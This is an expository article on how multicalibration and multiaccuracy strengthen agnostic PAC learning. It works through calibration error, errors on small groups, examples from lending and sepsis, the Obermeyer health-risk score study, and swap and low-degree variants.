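# How multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability go beyond agnostic PAC learning

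## Average loss, benchmark classes and calibration

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are standards for algorithms that estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a borrower repays a loan or that a student passes a test. Both come from research on algorithmic fairness and have close ties to learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can infer from examples. The established standard in learning theory, agnostic PAC learning, guarantees that the average error of a learned rule comes close to the smallest average error in some chosen collection of rules. The newer standards constrain the predictions on many parts of a population at once. What they add depends on the exact form of the agnostic PAC guarantee and on calibration, an idea from forecasting that predates all three.

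Each individual in a population has a record x, which contains everything known about them, and an outcome y, which might be 1 if a borrower repays and 0 if not. Two applicants with identical records may have different outcomes, so the theory assigns each x a true probability p*(x), the conditional probability that y = 1 given x. Nobody observes p*, which is also called the Bayes optimal predictor. A learning algorithm receives only a sample of n pairs (x, y), drawn independently from a distribution D over individuals and outcomes. From this sample it produces a predictor p, a function that gives each x a number in [0,1], which users read as the probability that y = 1.

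Kanade (2026), in *Agnostic Learning, Multicalibration, and Omniprediction*, calls the goal p ≈ p* unrealistic, since p* may be arbitrarily complex and the sample is finite. If every file is unique, the sample contains at most one outcome for each x, so estimating p*(x) is like estimating a coin's bias from one toss. Agnostic learning and calibration have more modest goals. Agnostic learning compares the loss of p with the losses of other rules, while calibration checks whether the predictions agree with outcomes on average.

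### Three ways to score a prediction

A loss function assigns a number to a prediction and an outcome. Its average over the distribution D, written L(p), is the quantity a learning algorithm is designed to make small.

Squared loss is (p(x) − y)². An applicant with prediction 0.8 who repays adds 0.04, and one who defaults adds 0.64. If the true probability is also 0.8, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, so even p* has a positive loss. A prediction of 0.6 for the same applicant has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20. The excess of 0.04 is the square of the gap between 0.6 and 0.8. That is no accident of the numbers: Roth, in *Uncertain*, a draft textbook, proves that a prediction at distance Δ from the true mean always has an excess squared loss of exactly Δ². Averaging over the population gives

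L(p) = L(p*) + E[(p(x) − p*(x))²],

where E stands for the average over D. Making squared loss small therefore means moving p closer to p*, on average. The catch is that L(p*) is unknown. A loss of 0.20 could belong to a perfect predictor of a very noisy outcome or to a poor predictor of an easy one.

The 0-1 loss applies to rules that answer yes or no, and equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A rule that predicts repayment for five applicants, of whom four repay, has an average 0-1 loss of 0.2. A cut-off, usually 1/2, turns a predictor into such a rule. This discards much information, because 0.51 and 0.99 both become yes. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, point out that the best rule for this loss may differ a good deal from the actual probabilities. The best rule depends only on which side of 1/2 each p*(x) lies.

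The correlation of a rule c with the labels is the average product E[c(x)(2y − 1)], where c takes values in [−1, 1] and 2y − 1 recodes the outcome as +1 or −1. For the five applicants, four products are +1 and one is −1, so the correlation is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. When c answers only +1 or −1, the correlation equals 1 minus twice the 0-1 loss, so the rule with the highest correlation also has the lowest loss. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule c = 0 as its baseline, which has zero correlation and corresponds to guessing at random for everybody. Correlation is also the usual scale for a weak agnostic learner, an algorithm that finds a rule with some correlation whenever a rule in the chosen class has noticeable correlation.

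### From PAC to agnostic PAC learning

Leslie Valiant introduced the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model in 1984 to interest computer scientists who study efficient computation in learning (Haussler, 2017, *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework*). In Valiant's version, a hidden target rule from a known class C labels every example without noise. The error of a learned rule h is the probability that h and the target disagree on a fresh draw from the distribution that supplied the sample. An algorithm learns C if, for every target in C and every distribution of individuals, with probability at least 1 − δ it produces a rule with error at most ε. Both the number of examples and the running time must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

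Researchers who worked with real data disliked the assumption about the target. Haussler lists it among the two most common complaints about the model, because outside of theory there is often no target rule, and the labels contain noise. In the notation above, Valiant assumes that p* takes only the values 0 and 1 and belongs to C, and neither condition holds for loan repayment.

Kearns and colleagues set out to drop it. They chose the word "agnostic", from a root meaning "not known", because the designer of the algorithm gives up the belief that outcomes have a simple explanation. Without a target in C, though, "error at most ε" may be out of reach for any rule at all, and the learner needs some other yardstick. They supplied one in the form of a "touchstone class", here the benchmark class C: a set of rules whose best member sets the standard. An algorithm is an agnostic PAC learner for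 C if the rule h that it returns satisfies

L(h) ≤ min over c in C of L(c) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The order of the quantifiers matters. The algorithm and the sample-size function n(ε, δ) are fixed first. The user may then set ε and δ anywhere between 0 and 1, and D may be any distribution. The same function n must work for every choice. The probability 1 − δ is over the draw of the sample, since an unlucky draw can be too unrepresentative for any algorithm to learn from. On an ordinary draw, the loss of the learned rule may exceed the minimum loss in C by at most ε. That minimum is over true losses, so the benchmark is the rule that someone with full knowledge of D would pick from C.

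"Agnostic" thus means that the guarantee assumes nothing about p*. If p* is 1/2 everywhere, every yes-or-no rule has a 0-1 loss of 1/2, so the inequality holds trivially. If some rule in C is perfect, the minimum is 0 and the inequality becomes Valiant's. The guarantee still assumes that the examples are independent, as Kearns and colleagues say explicitly, and that the future population follows the same distribution as the sample. Many versions of the definition let the algorithm return a rule h outside C, as long as its loss is low enough.

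### How many examples a finite class needs

When C is finite, it is enough to compute each rule's average loss on the sample and return the rule h with the smallest. Suppose each rule's sample loss is within ε/2 of its true loss. Then the true loss of h is at most its sample loss plus ε/2. The sample loss of h is at most that of the best rule in C, which is at most the best rule's true loss plus ε/2. So the true loss of h exceeds that of the best rule by at most ε.

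What remains is to make the supposition likely. For one fixed rule, the probability that an average over n independent examples strays by more than ε/2 shrinks exponentially in nε² (Hoeffding's inequality). The probability that any of the |C| rules strays is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. The size of the class therefore multiplies the failure probability, and a logarithmic increase in n cancels it. For losses between 0 and 1, Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, gives the sufficient sample size

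n = (2/ε²) · ln((|C| + 1)/δ).

With a thousand rules and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to about 7,900 examples. A million rules need about 13,400, less than twice as many. Greater precision requires much more data, since halving ε quadruples the number of examples.

Learning takes far fewer examples under Valiant's stronger assumption that some rule in C is perfect. The bound in Haussler is then (1/ε)(ln|C| + ln(1/δ)), or about 200 examples for the same thousand rules. In the agnostic case, the 1/ε² cannot be improved to 1/ε. Sutherland cites a lower bound showing that for every learning algorithm there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, the excess loss is at least √(d/(320n)). Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of individuals that its rules can label in every possible way. The hard distributions have outcome probabilities near 1/2 for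 some rarely seen individuals, so a learner needs many examples to tell which outcome is more likely for them.

These counts cover only data. When C is large, finding the rule with the smallest sample loss can require an infeasible amount of computation, even if the sample is modest.

### What the inequality compares

The agnostic inequality compares L(h) with the loss of the best rule in C, and both are averages over the whole population. Two rules with a 0-1 loss of 0.1 can make their mistakes on entirely different people, yet the inequality is the same for both.

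The guarantee also compares the learned rule only with the rules in C. Suppose the best rule in C errs on 30 percent of applicants, while the rule that applies a cut-off of 1/2 to p* errs on 5 percent. A learned rule that errs on 31 percent then meets the guarantee with ε = 0.01. The algorithm did what the definition requires, but C was a poor benchmark. A user who knows only that the guarantee holds cannot tell whether 31 percent is close to the lowest error any rule could achieve.

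### Accuracy in expectation and calibration

Calibration compares predictions directly with outcomes, without a benchmark class. The weakest such check is accuracy in expectation, which requires the average prediction to equal the average outcome. Kanade measures the failure by |E[y] − E[p(x)]|. If forecasts average 0.40 and it rains on 30 percent of days, subtracting 0.10 from each forecast removes the error. Roth shows that correcting a gap of Δ this way also lowers the squared loss by exactly Δ².

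A forecaster with no skill can easily make the average forecast match the average outcome. Roth considers one who announces a 100 percent chance of rain if it rained yesterday and 0 percent if it did not. Over T days, the forecasts are the outcomes shifted by one day, so the two averages differ by at most 1/T. If rain and sunshine alternate for 100 days, starting with rain after a dry day, the forecaster is wrong every day, but the average forecast is 0.5 and it rains on half of the days.

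Calibration rules this out by checking each forecast value separately. Among the days with a forecast of v, a fraction v should have rain; in symbols, E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v that the predictor uses. Casacuberta and colleagues credit the notion to the forecasting literature and cite work by Dawid from 1982. The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a predictor falls short:

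ECE = E[ |E[y | p(x)] − p(x)| ].

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, with each forecast value weighted by how often the forecaster uses it. In the alternating weather example, the ECE is 1, the worst possible value.

Suppose a less extreme forecaster gives a 0.8 chance of rain on 40 of 100 days and 0.2 on the other 60. It rains on 28 of the 40 days and 15 of the 60, so the observed frequencies are 0.70 and 0.25, and the ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07. The average forecast is 0.44 and the overall frequency of rain is 0.43, so the error in expectation is only 0.01. It is this small because the underestimates on the 60 days offset most of the overestimates on the 40. The ECE doesn't let errors at different forecast values offset each other, so the error in expectation never exceeds it.

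Replacing 0.8 by 0.70 and 0.2 by 0.25 calibrates the forecaster perfectly on these days and lowers the squared loss from 0.2020 to 0.1965. The drop of 0.0055 equals the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, in agreement with a theorem in Roth. When a predictor uses a continuum of values, hardly any two individuals share a prediction, so one first rounds the predictions to a grid, which can raise the squared loss slightly.

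A forecaster who gives 0.43 every day is perfectly calibrated, because all the days receive the same forecast and the frequency of rain among them is 0.43. In any population, the constant prediction E[y] is perfectly calibrated for the same reason, even though it ignores x and gives a day of black clouds the same forecast as a clear one.

| Forecaster | Error in expectation | ECE | Squared loss |
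|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.2020 |
| 0.70 or 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.1965 |
| 0.43 every day | 0 | 0 | 0.2451 |

The constant forecaster has lower calibration error than the first forecaster but higher squared loss. Roth explains this by splitting squared loss into the squared calibration error and a remainder that some authors call refinement error. Recalibration removes the calibration error and leaves the refinement error, which is the constant forecaster's entire loss. The true probability p* is also perfectly calibrated, so a forecaster can have zero calibration error whether it predicts each individual's true probability or uses no information about individuals.

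Calibration also pools all days with the same forecast, whether in summer or winter, whereas multicalibration requires forecasts to match observed frequencies within every group in a chosen class.

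## How a predictor with low average loss can be wrong about a group

A lender's predictor can come very close to the lowest squared loss in its benchmark class C and still underestimate a group's repayment rate by 20 percentage points. The group may be so small that the error barely affects the average loss. Or C may contain no rule that does better for the group, in which case the predictor meets the agnostic guarantee however large the error is. Predictions can also match a group's overall repayment rate only because errors on different members cancel out. These problems can occur together, but they need different remedies.

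### A small group hardly moves the average

Suppose that every applicant repays with probability 0.8, and that a predictor assigns 0.6 to a group that makes up 1 percent of applicants and 0.8 to everyone else. The error of 0.2 adds 0.2² = 0.04 to each group member's expected squared loss, so the loss over the whole population rises from 0.16 to 0.1604. An error of 0.02 for every applicant would raise the loss by the same amount.

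The general rule is short to derive. Let S be a group of mass γ, which means that a randomly drawn individual belongs to S with probability γ. Write δ for the average of y − p(x) over the members of S. (This δ is an error on a group and has nothing to do with a learner's failure probability.) The natural repair adds δ to every prediction in S and leaves the others alone. Call the repaired predictor p′. For a member of S, the loss changes from (y − p)² to (y − p − δ)², which is a drop of 2δ(y − p) − δ². Since y − p averages δ over S, the drop averages 2δ² − δ² = δ². Nothing changes outside S, so

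L(p) − L(p′) = γδ².

Roth proves this identity for any group and any predictor. If the shift pushes a prediction above 1 or below 0, moving it back to that limit lowers the loss a little more, because every outcome is 0 or 1. In the lending example, the formula gives the correct value, 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004.

*On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) contains a related result that covers both squared loss and log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. When predictions are off for some group, one more simple correction lowers the loss by an amount that depends on how far off they are.

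A difference of 0.0004 is also hard to detect in data. On a fresh sample of 10,000 applicants, this predictor's average loss typically differs from its true value by about 0.0024, six times the loss that the error adds. But the sample also contains about 100 members of the group, and their repayment rate typically differs from 0.8 by only 0.04. Although the average loss doesn't indicate that this group needs checking, the error is easy to find by comparing the group's repayment rate with the prediction of 0.6.

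How large an error does the agnostic guarantee allow? Suppose that p satisfies it, so that L(p) is at most ε above the lowest loss in C, and suppose that p′ belongs to C. The lowest loss in C is then at most L(p′), which equals L(p) − γδ². Hence L(p) ≤ L(p) − γδ² + ε, and therefore

|δ| ≤ √(ε/γ).

In the lending example, ε = 0.0004 and γ = 0.01, so the bound is 0.2, and the error equals it exactly. The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. For other values of ε and γ, it gives the following largest possible errors.

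| Group's share of the population | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10 percent | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1 percent | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

When ε is 0.01, the bound on the error for a group that makes up 1 percent of the population is 1, which rules out nothing. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 on that group, the learner would need ε = 0.000025.

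Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) prove a closely related bound in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. They bound the expected calibration error among the members of one group, which also reflects errors at individual prediction values. For squared loss, this error is at most 2√(e/γ), where e is the predictor's loss minus that of an ideal score based on both the record and group membership.

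They also show that the dependence on γ is unavoidable in the worst case. On distributions they construct, every score learned from n examples has, with constant probability, a calibration gap of order at least 1/√(γn), yet the score with the smallest training loss has an excess loss of order at most 1/n. The gap shrinks at this rate because a sample of n examples contains about γn members of the group, and an average over γn outcomes is uncertain by roughly 1/√(γn). Roth lets the permitted error on a group grow at the same rate, 1/√γ, for this reason. So some of the error on a small group comes from having few examples, and no choice of loss function would remove it. A lack of examples doesn't explain the lender's mistake in the example, since 100 members were enough to expose it.

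### The corrected predictor may lie outside the class

The bound of √(ε/γ) depends on the assumption that p′ belongs to C. This holds if C consists of all linear functions of the record, p is one of them, and the record has a yes-or-no entry for membership in S, because adding δ on S then produces another linear function. The assumption can fail for a class of small decision trees, because the adjustment may need a tree larger than the class allows. When p′ is outside C, the derivation fails, and even ε = 0 puts no limit on δ beyond the trivial one.

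*Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, a tutorial by Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), gives an example in which half of all patients develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but the rate is 80 percent among women and 20 percent among men. Suppose C contains only constant predictions. The best of them is 0.5, with a squared loss of 0.25, so it meets the agnostic guarantee with ε = 0. Yet it is 30 percentage points too low for women and 30 too high for men. Neither group is small, so correcting both errors would lower the loss substantially, to 0.16, but no rule in C can do this because each one makes the same prediction for everyone.

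A predictor can be wrong about a group even when the class C is not absurdly poor and the predictor beats every rule in it by a wide margin. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this happens for the largest group, the whole population. Each record is a string of k independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The outcome y is the parity of the string, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The class C contains the k rules that copy a single bit. We take k to be at least 2, because with k = 1 the copied bit would be the parity itself.

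A single bit then carries no information about the outcome, because the remaining bits are as likely to make the total odd as even. Each rule in C is wrong half the time and has a squared loss of 1/2. The constant prediction 1/2 has a loss of only 1/4, and no predictor that uses only one bit can do better.

Another predictor gives 1 when the parity is 1 and 1/2 otherwise. Its loss is 0 on the odd strings and 1/4 on the even strings, so its average loss is 1/8, which is half the loss of the constant and a quarter of the loss of any rule in C. However, its average prediction is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4, while the true rate is 1/2. For k = 2 there are only four records, so these figures can be checked by hand.

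| Record | Outcome | Prediction | Prediction minus 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 01 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The last column shows the natural repair, which is to subtract 1/4 from every prediction. With γ = 1 and an error of 1/4, this should lower the loss by 1/16. Every repaired prediction is 1/4 away from its outcome, so the loss does fall by that amount, from 1/8 to 1/16. But neither the original predictor nor the repaired one is in C, and the agnostic inequality does not compare their losses.

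A predictor can improve on the constant 1/2 and still lose the accuracy in expectation that the constant had. The constant is 1/2 too low on the odd strings and 1/2 too high on the even ones, so its errors cancel in the average. Raising the prediction to 1 on the odd strings removes the errors there, but then nothing offsets the errors on the even strings. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that moving predictions towards the true probabilities never raises the expected loss, even when only some of the predictions move, as here.

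A cut-off of 3/4 separates the two outcomes perfectly, but the predictor's values are misleading if read as probabilities. None of the strings with a prediction of 1/2 has the outcome, and the predicted number of cases is 50 percent higher than the actual number. A test of ordinary calibration would detect this, because the expected calibration error is 1/4.

The example shows what the agnostic definition permits, not what learning algorithms tend to produce. An algorithm that had discovered the parity would be unlikely to predict 1/2 for half of the strings. Casacuberta and colleagues prove a general theorem of the same kind for many other classes, but in the experiments in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024), ordinary training often left only modest calibration errors on the groups tested.

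Liu and colleagues split the excess loss in a way that shows where the agnostic guarantee stops. For squared loss, the gap between a predictor and the ideal score is the sum of three terms:

- the predictor's loss minus the lowest loss in C
- the lowest loss in C minus the loss of the best possible function of the record
- the loss due to information about group membership that the record lacks.

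The agnostic guarantee limits only how much the predictor's loss exceeds that of the best predictor in C. In the sepsis example that excess is zero. If the record states the patient's sex, the whole 0.09 arises because C is too limited. If the record contains no information about sex, the 0.09 comes from that missing information. A richer class would then not help, and the hospital would have to collect more information about each patient.

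### Errors that cancel inside a group

Checking a predictor's average on a group, or even its calibration there, can also miss serious errors about the group's members. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which introduced multicalibration, describes a mortgage lender and a community whose members are, on average, unlikely to repay. An algorithm trained to maximize the lender's returns might optimize its predictions for applicants outside the community, where there is more to gain, and give everyone inside it the same low score.

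Suppose the community has 1,000 members. Half are qualified and would repay with probability 0.9, the other half would repay with probability 0.1, and everyone gets a score of 0.5. About 450 of the qualified members and 50 of the others would repay, so the score equals the community's repayment rate. Because the score is the same for everyone, this makes it calibrated on the community. Yet it is 0.4 too low for the qualified members and 0.4 too high for the others.

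If the lender approves only applicants with a score of at least 0.7, it turns down the whole community, including the 450 qualified members who would have repaid. With the true probabilities, it would have approved exactly the 500 qualified members. The squared loss within the community is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the true probabilities. If the community makes up 1 percent of all applicants, this difference adds only 0.0016 to the lender's overall loss, which is too little to reveal the problem, and the calibration check doesn't reveal it either.

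Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that giving every member of a community the community's average can discriminate while satisfying calibration. Liu and colleagues call such a score "pathological". It would fail the same calibration check if the check covered only the qualified members. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues write that earlier work had mostly applied calibration to a few large groups, often disjoint and defined by attributes such as race or gender.

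Demanding accuracy on every conceivable subgroup amounts to demanding perfect predictions, which no small sample can support. Hansen and colleagues remark that for nearly any imperfect predictor, one can construct a group on which it fails by collecting the people it got wrong. Such a group may be identifiable only in hindsight. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts rain with probability 0.8 on each of ten days in one city and 0.2 in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the first city could complain that its two sunny days received a forecast of 0.8 while the sunny days in the other city received 0.2, but nothing known beforehand distinguished those two days from the first city's rainy ones.

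The qualified mortgage applicants, by contrast, must have something in their records that distinguishes them from their neighbours, because their true probabilities are 0.9 and true probabilities are conditional on the record. Otherwise, p* would be 0.5 for everyone in the community, and no other score would be better. The complaint against the lender is therefore only as strong as the claim that someone could have identified the qualified members from the data with a reasonable amount of computation.

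### A case from health care

The best-documented real case of a score that was wrong about a group has a different main cause. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial risk score that American health systems use to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. The paper used scores, records and later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically flagged patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

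Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients. To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the Black share of flagged patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. In practice, doctors' reviews did little to offset the gap. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the programme had drawn patients at random from each band of scores.

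The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted the next year's medical costs. Its predictions were nearly right for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues connect this gap with barriers to access and with how Black patients and the health system interact. Because of the gap, an accurate prediction of cost will understate how ill Black patients are.

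The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same sample, inputs and training process, and changed only the label, from future cost to an index that combined cost with health. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

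So the main cause was the choice of label. Hansen and colleagues cite the study as a case of calibration that differs by race, which is true only if the outcome is health, not cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* also attributes the problem mainly to the mismatch between target and proxy rather than to the usual kind of model bias. The case shows how much a group error can matter when a cut-off decides who receives help, and how comparing groups can expose it. But it is weak evidence that lowering average loss made predictions worse for one group. With cost as y, a predictor could match the outcome rates of every group in the hospital's records and still rank Black patients below equally sick White ones.

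## Accuracy and calibration on every group of a class

In the sepsis and mortgage examples, the predictions were wrong about people who could have been identified from their records. Three conditions limit such errors. From weakest to strongest, they are multiaccuracy, calibrated multiaccuracy and multicalibration. Each depends on a benchmark class C, which here is a collection of groups. A function c represents each group, with c(x) = 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else.

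### Two groups with opposite errors

Suppose a population consists of two groups, S and T, with 200 people each. A predictor gives 0.2 to half of each group and 0.8 to the other half.

| Group | Prediction | People | Number with the outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.2 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| S | 0.8 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| T | 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 0.00 |
| T | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Everyone | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 0.20 |
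| Everyone | 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 |

A predictor p is multiaccurate on C, with error at most τ, if

|E[c(x)(y − p(x))]| ≤ τ for every c in C.

In S, the predictions add up to 20 outcomes among the people with 0.2, but 40 occur. Among the people with 0.8, they add up to 80, but 60 occur. These two errors cancel. The errors in T have the opposite signs and also cancel, so the predictor is multiaccurate on S and T with τ = 0.

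Multiaccuracy rules out predictions that are too high or too low on average for a group, such as the sepsis prediction of 0.5 for women and men alike. But it allows arbitrary distinctions within a group. In an example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, everyone in a group has a true probability of 1/2, but the predictor assigns 1 to half of the members and 0 to the rest. The average prediction for the group is correct, although each individual prediction is off by 1/2.

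Calibrated multiaccuracy also requires p to be calibrated over the whole population, with an ECE of at most τ. The predictor in the table meets this requirement too, because the outcome occurs for 40 of the 200 people assigned 0.2 and for 160 of the 200 people assigned 0.8.

Yet within each group it is off by 0.2 at both values. Its predictions are too extreme for S and not extreme enough for T. Suppose the outcome is repayment and a lender refuses everyone with a prediction of 0.2. Of the 100 people refused in S, 40 would have repaid, while none of those refused in T would have. The lender's loans to S also default at a rate of 40 percent, twice the predicted 20 percent.

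Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration inside each group: E[y | p(x) = v, c(x) = 1] = v for every group c in C and every value v that the predictor uses there. A common approximate version is

Σ_v |E[c(x) · 1{p(x) = v} · (y − v)]| ≤ τ for every c in C,

where 1{p(x) = v} equals 1 for people with the prediction v and 0 for the others. For S, the sum is 20/400 + 20/400 = 0.1. The absolute values prevent the errors at 0.2 and 0.8 from cancelling. Without them the formula would be that of multiaccuracy, so a multicalibrated predictor is always multiaccurate. If C includes the whole population as one of its groups, the predictor is also calibrated overall.

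Replacing each prediction with the rate in its row of the table gives a multicalibrated predictor, with the values 0.4 and 0.6 in S and 0 and 1 in T. Predicting 0.5 for all 400 people is also multicalibrated, because exactly half of each group has the outcome. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) points out that the definition can still permit predictions much coarser than the true probabilities. How coarse they can be depends on C.

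### Which groups the class contains

Suppose the people with a prediction of 0.8 are exactly those who have a savings account. This group overlaps both S and T, and its outcome rate is 0.8. Once C contains it, the constant 0.5 fails multiaccuracy. If C also contains the four combinations of group and account, such as "in S and has an account", multiaccuracy requires the average prediction on each combination to match its rate in the table. The original predictor then fails too, because it gives 0.8 to a combination with a rate of 0.6. So with a richer class, multiaccuracy, the weakest definition, can be enough to rule out an error that only multicalibration rules out with a smaller class.

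Hébert-Johnson and colleagues let C be any family of sufficiently large groups whose membership a bounded computation can decide from the record. Their examples include conjunctions of four attributes and decision trees of limited depth. With 50 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 3.7 million conjunctions of exactly four, counting both possible answers for each attribute. C can be as broad as all circuits of polynomial size, which cover every group an efficient computation could pick out.

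None of these groups has to be defined by race, gender or any other protected attribute. The qualified members of a disadvantaged community are protected if some rule in C identifies them, even if no one thought of them as a group beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues mention the legal advantage that the method does not single out groups for special treatment based on sensitive attributes, since some jurisdictions prohibit such treatment.

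If C contained every possible group, the predictor would have to be nearly perfect, which a small sample cannot support. The proof is short. Let U be the set of people for whom the prediction is too low, meaning p*(x) > p(x). If p is multiaccurate with error τ on both U and its complement, then adding the two errors gives

E[|p*(x) − p(x)|] ≤ 2τ.

The errors inside U all have the same sign, so they cannot cancel, and the same is true outside U. Multiaccuracy on all groups is therefore enough to force the predictor to be close to p* for nearly everyone, and so is calibration on all groups. Restricting the groups to a class C avoids this requirement because, in general, no rule in C describes U.

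The true probabilities p* themselves are multicalibrated on every class, so the requirement never conflicts with perfect prediction.

### How much error a small group may have

Each definition above has a tolerance τ, but papers apply it to different quantities. The formulas in this section average over the whole population, which multiplies a group's error by its share of the population. The error within a group of share γ can therefore be as large as τ/γ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead limit the error conditional on membership, so the same bound holds within every group, but they require each group to have at least a minimum share.

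A compromise is to measure each group's error relative to the random fluctuation expected in a group of that size. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) scales the errors this way and reports the largest. The fluctuation shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so the permitted error is roughly τ/√γ if the groups have similar predictions. With τ = 0.01, the three conventions allow the following errors among a group's members.

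| Group's share | Conditional on the group | Scaled by fluctuation | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.02 |
| 10 percent | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 1 percent | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Weighting by size gives the smallest group no protection. Limiting its error to 0.05 would require a τ of 0.0005. The conditional convention protects that group best but needs the most data. Estimating a rate near 1/2 with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 members, which for a 1 percent group means a sample of about 250,000 people.

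In an audit, it is natural to measure a group's error relative to sampling fluctuations. The lender's prediction of 0.6 was 0.2 too low for 1 percent of applicants. Weighted by the group's size, that error is only 0.002. But in a sample with 100 members of the group, fluctuations are about √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, so the error is about four times as large as the fluctuations. *MCGrad* (2025) uses a closely related measure and reports that a calibrated predictor has an average ratio of about 1.6 in large samples.

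### Adding up errors over the predicted values

A similar problem arises when a predictor uses many values. Suppose it spreads a group that makes up the whole population evenly over 1,000 values and is off by 0.2 at each. The weighted error at each value is only 0.0002, so the predictor could satisfy a limit applied to each value separately. The ECE-style sum in the formula above avoids this problem because the 1,000 terms add up to 0.2.

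Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent it by limiting the error among the people who share a predicted value, however few they are, and exempting a small part of each group. In the version for algorithms, they sort predictions into intervals. With ten intervals and a tolerance of 0.1, they ignore any interval that holds less than 1 percent of the group, so they exempt at most a tenth of the group.

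An error measure can also penalize large gaps more heavily. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* studies averages of the gap raised to a power between 1 and 2. A gap of 0.2 for all members of a group gives the same ECE as a gap of 0.4 for half of them and none for the rest, but the average squared gap is 0.04 in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

Swap multicalibration changes the order of two operations. The ordinary error is the largest sum that a single group produces over all values. The swap error picks the worst group separately at each value and then adds:

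Σ_v max over c in C of |E[c(x) · 1{p(x) = v} · (y − v)]|.

In the original table, both errors equal 0.1 for the class {S, T}. Suppose instead that the predictor is wrong about S only when it predicts 0.2, where the rate in S is 0.4, and wrong about T only when it predicts 0.8, where the rate in T is 1. Each group then has an error of 0.05, so the ordinary error is 0.05, but the swap error is 0.1.

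The swap error is always at least as large as the ordinary error, and the difference is limited. Casacuberta and colleagues describe the two notions as essentially the same up to polynomial changes in the error. A rounding argument, which Okoroafor (2026) traces to earlier work in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, illustrates this. If we start with an ordinary error of 0.0001 and round the predictions to the midpoints of 100 equal intervals, the old errors contribute at most 0.0001 for the worst group at each new value, or 0.01 over all 100 values. Rounding moves each prediction by at most 0.005, so the swap error after rounding is at most 0.015.

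Swap error is the stronger notion, but it can be easier to measure in a finished predictor than ordinary error. Measuring it takes a separate search for the worst group at each predicted value. Measuring the ordinary error requires finding one group that is bad across all the values together. Okoroafor proves that for some classes even approximating the ordinary error is NP-hard, although each separate search is fast.

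### Between multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, place the definitions on a single scale. They insert a weight w that depends on the prediction and require

|E[c(x) · w(p(x)) · (y − p(x))]| ≤ α for every c in C and every w in a class W.

If W contains only the constant 1, this is multiaccuracy. If W contains the functions that equal 1 on one narrow interval of predictions and 0 elsewhere, it is full multicalibration. Degree-k multicalibration lies between them and uses the powers 1, v, v², …, v^(k−1).

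Degree 2 also requires E[c(x)p(x)(y − p(x))] to be close to 0 for each group. The predictor in the table fails this condition on S. Its unweighted errors there cancel, but the factor p(x) makes the errors at 0.8 count four times as much as those at 0.2, so the average is (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 20)/400 = −0.03. For T it is +0.03.

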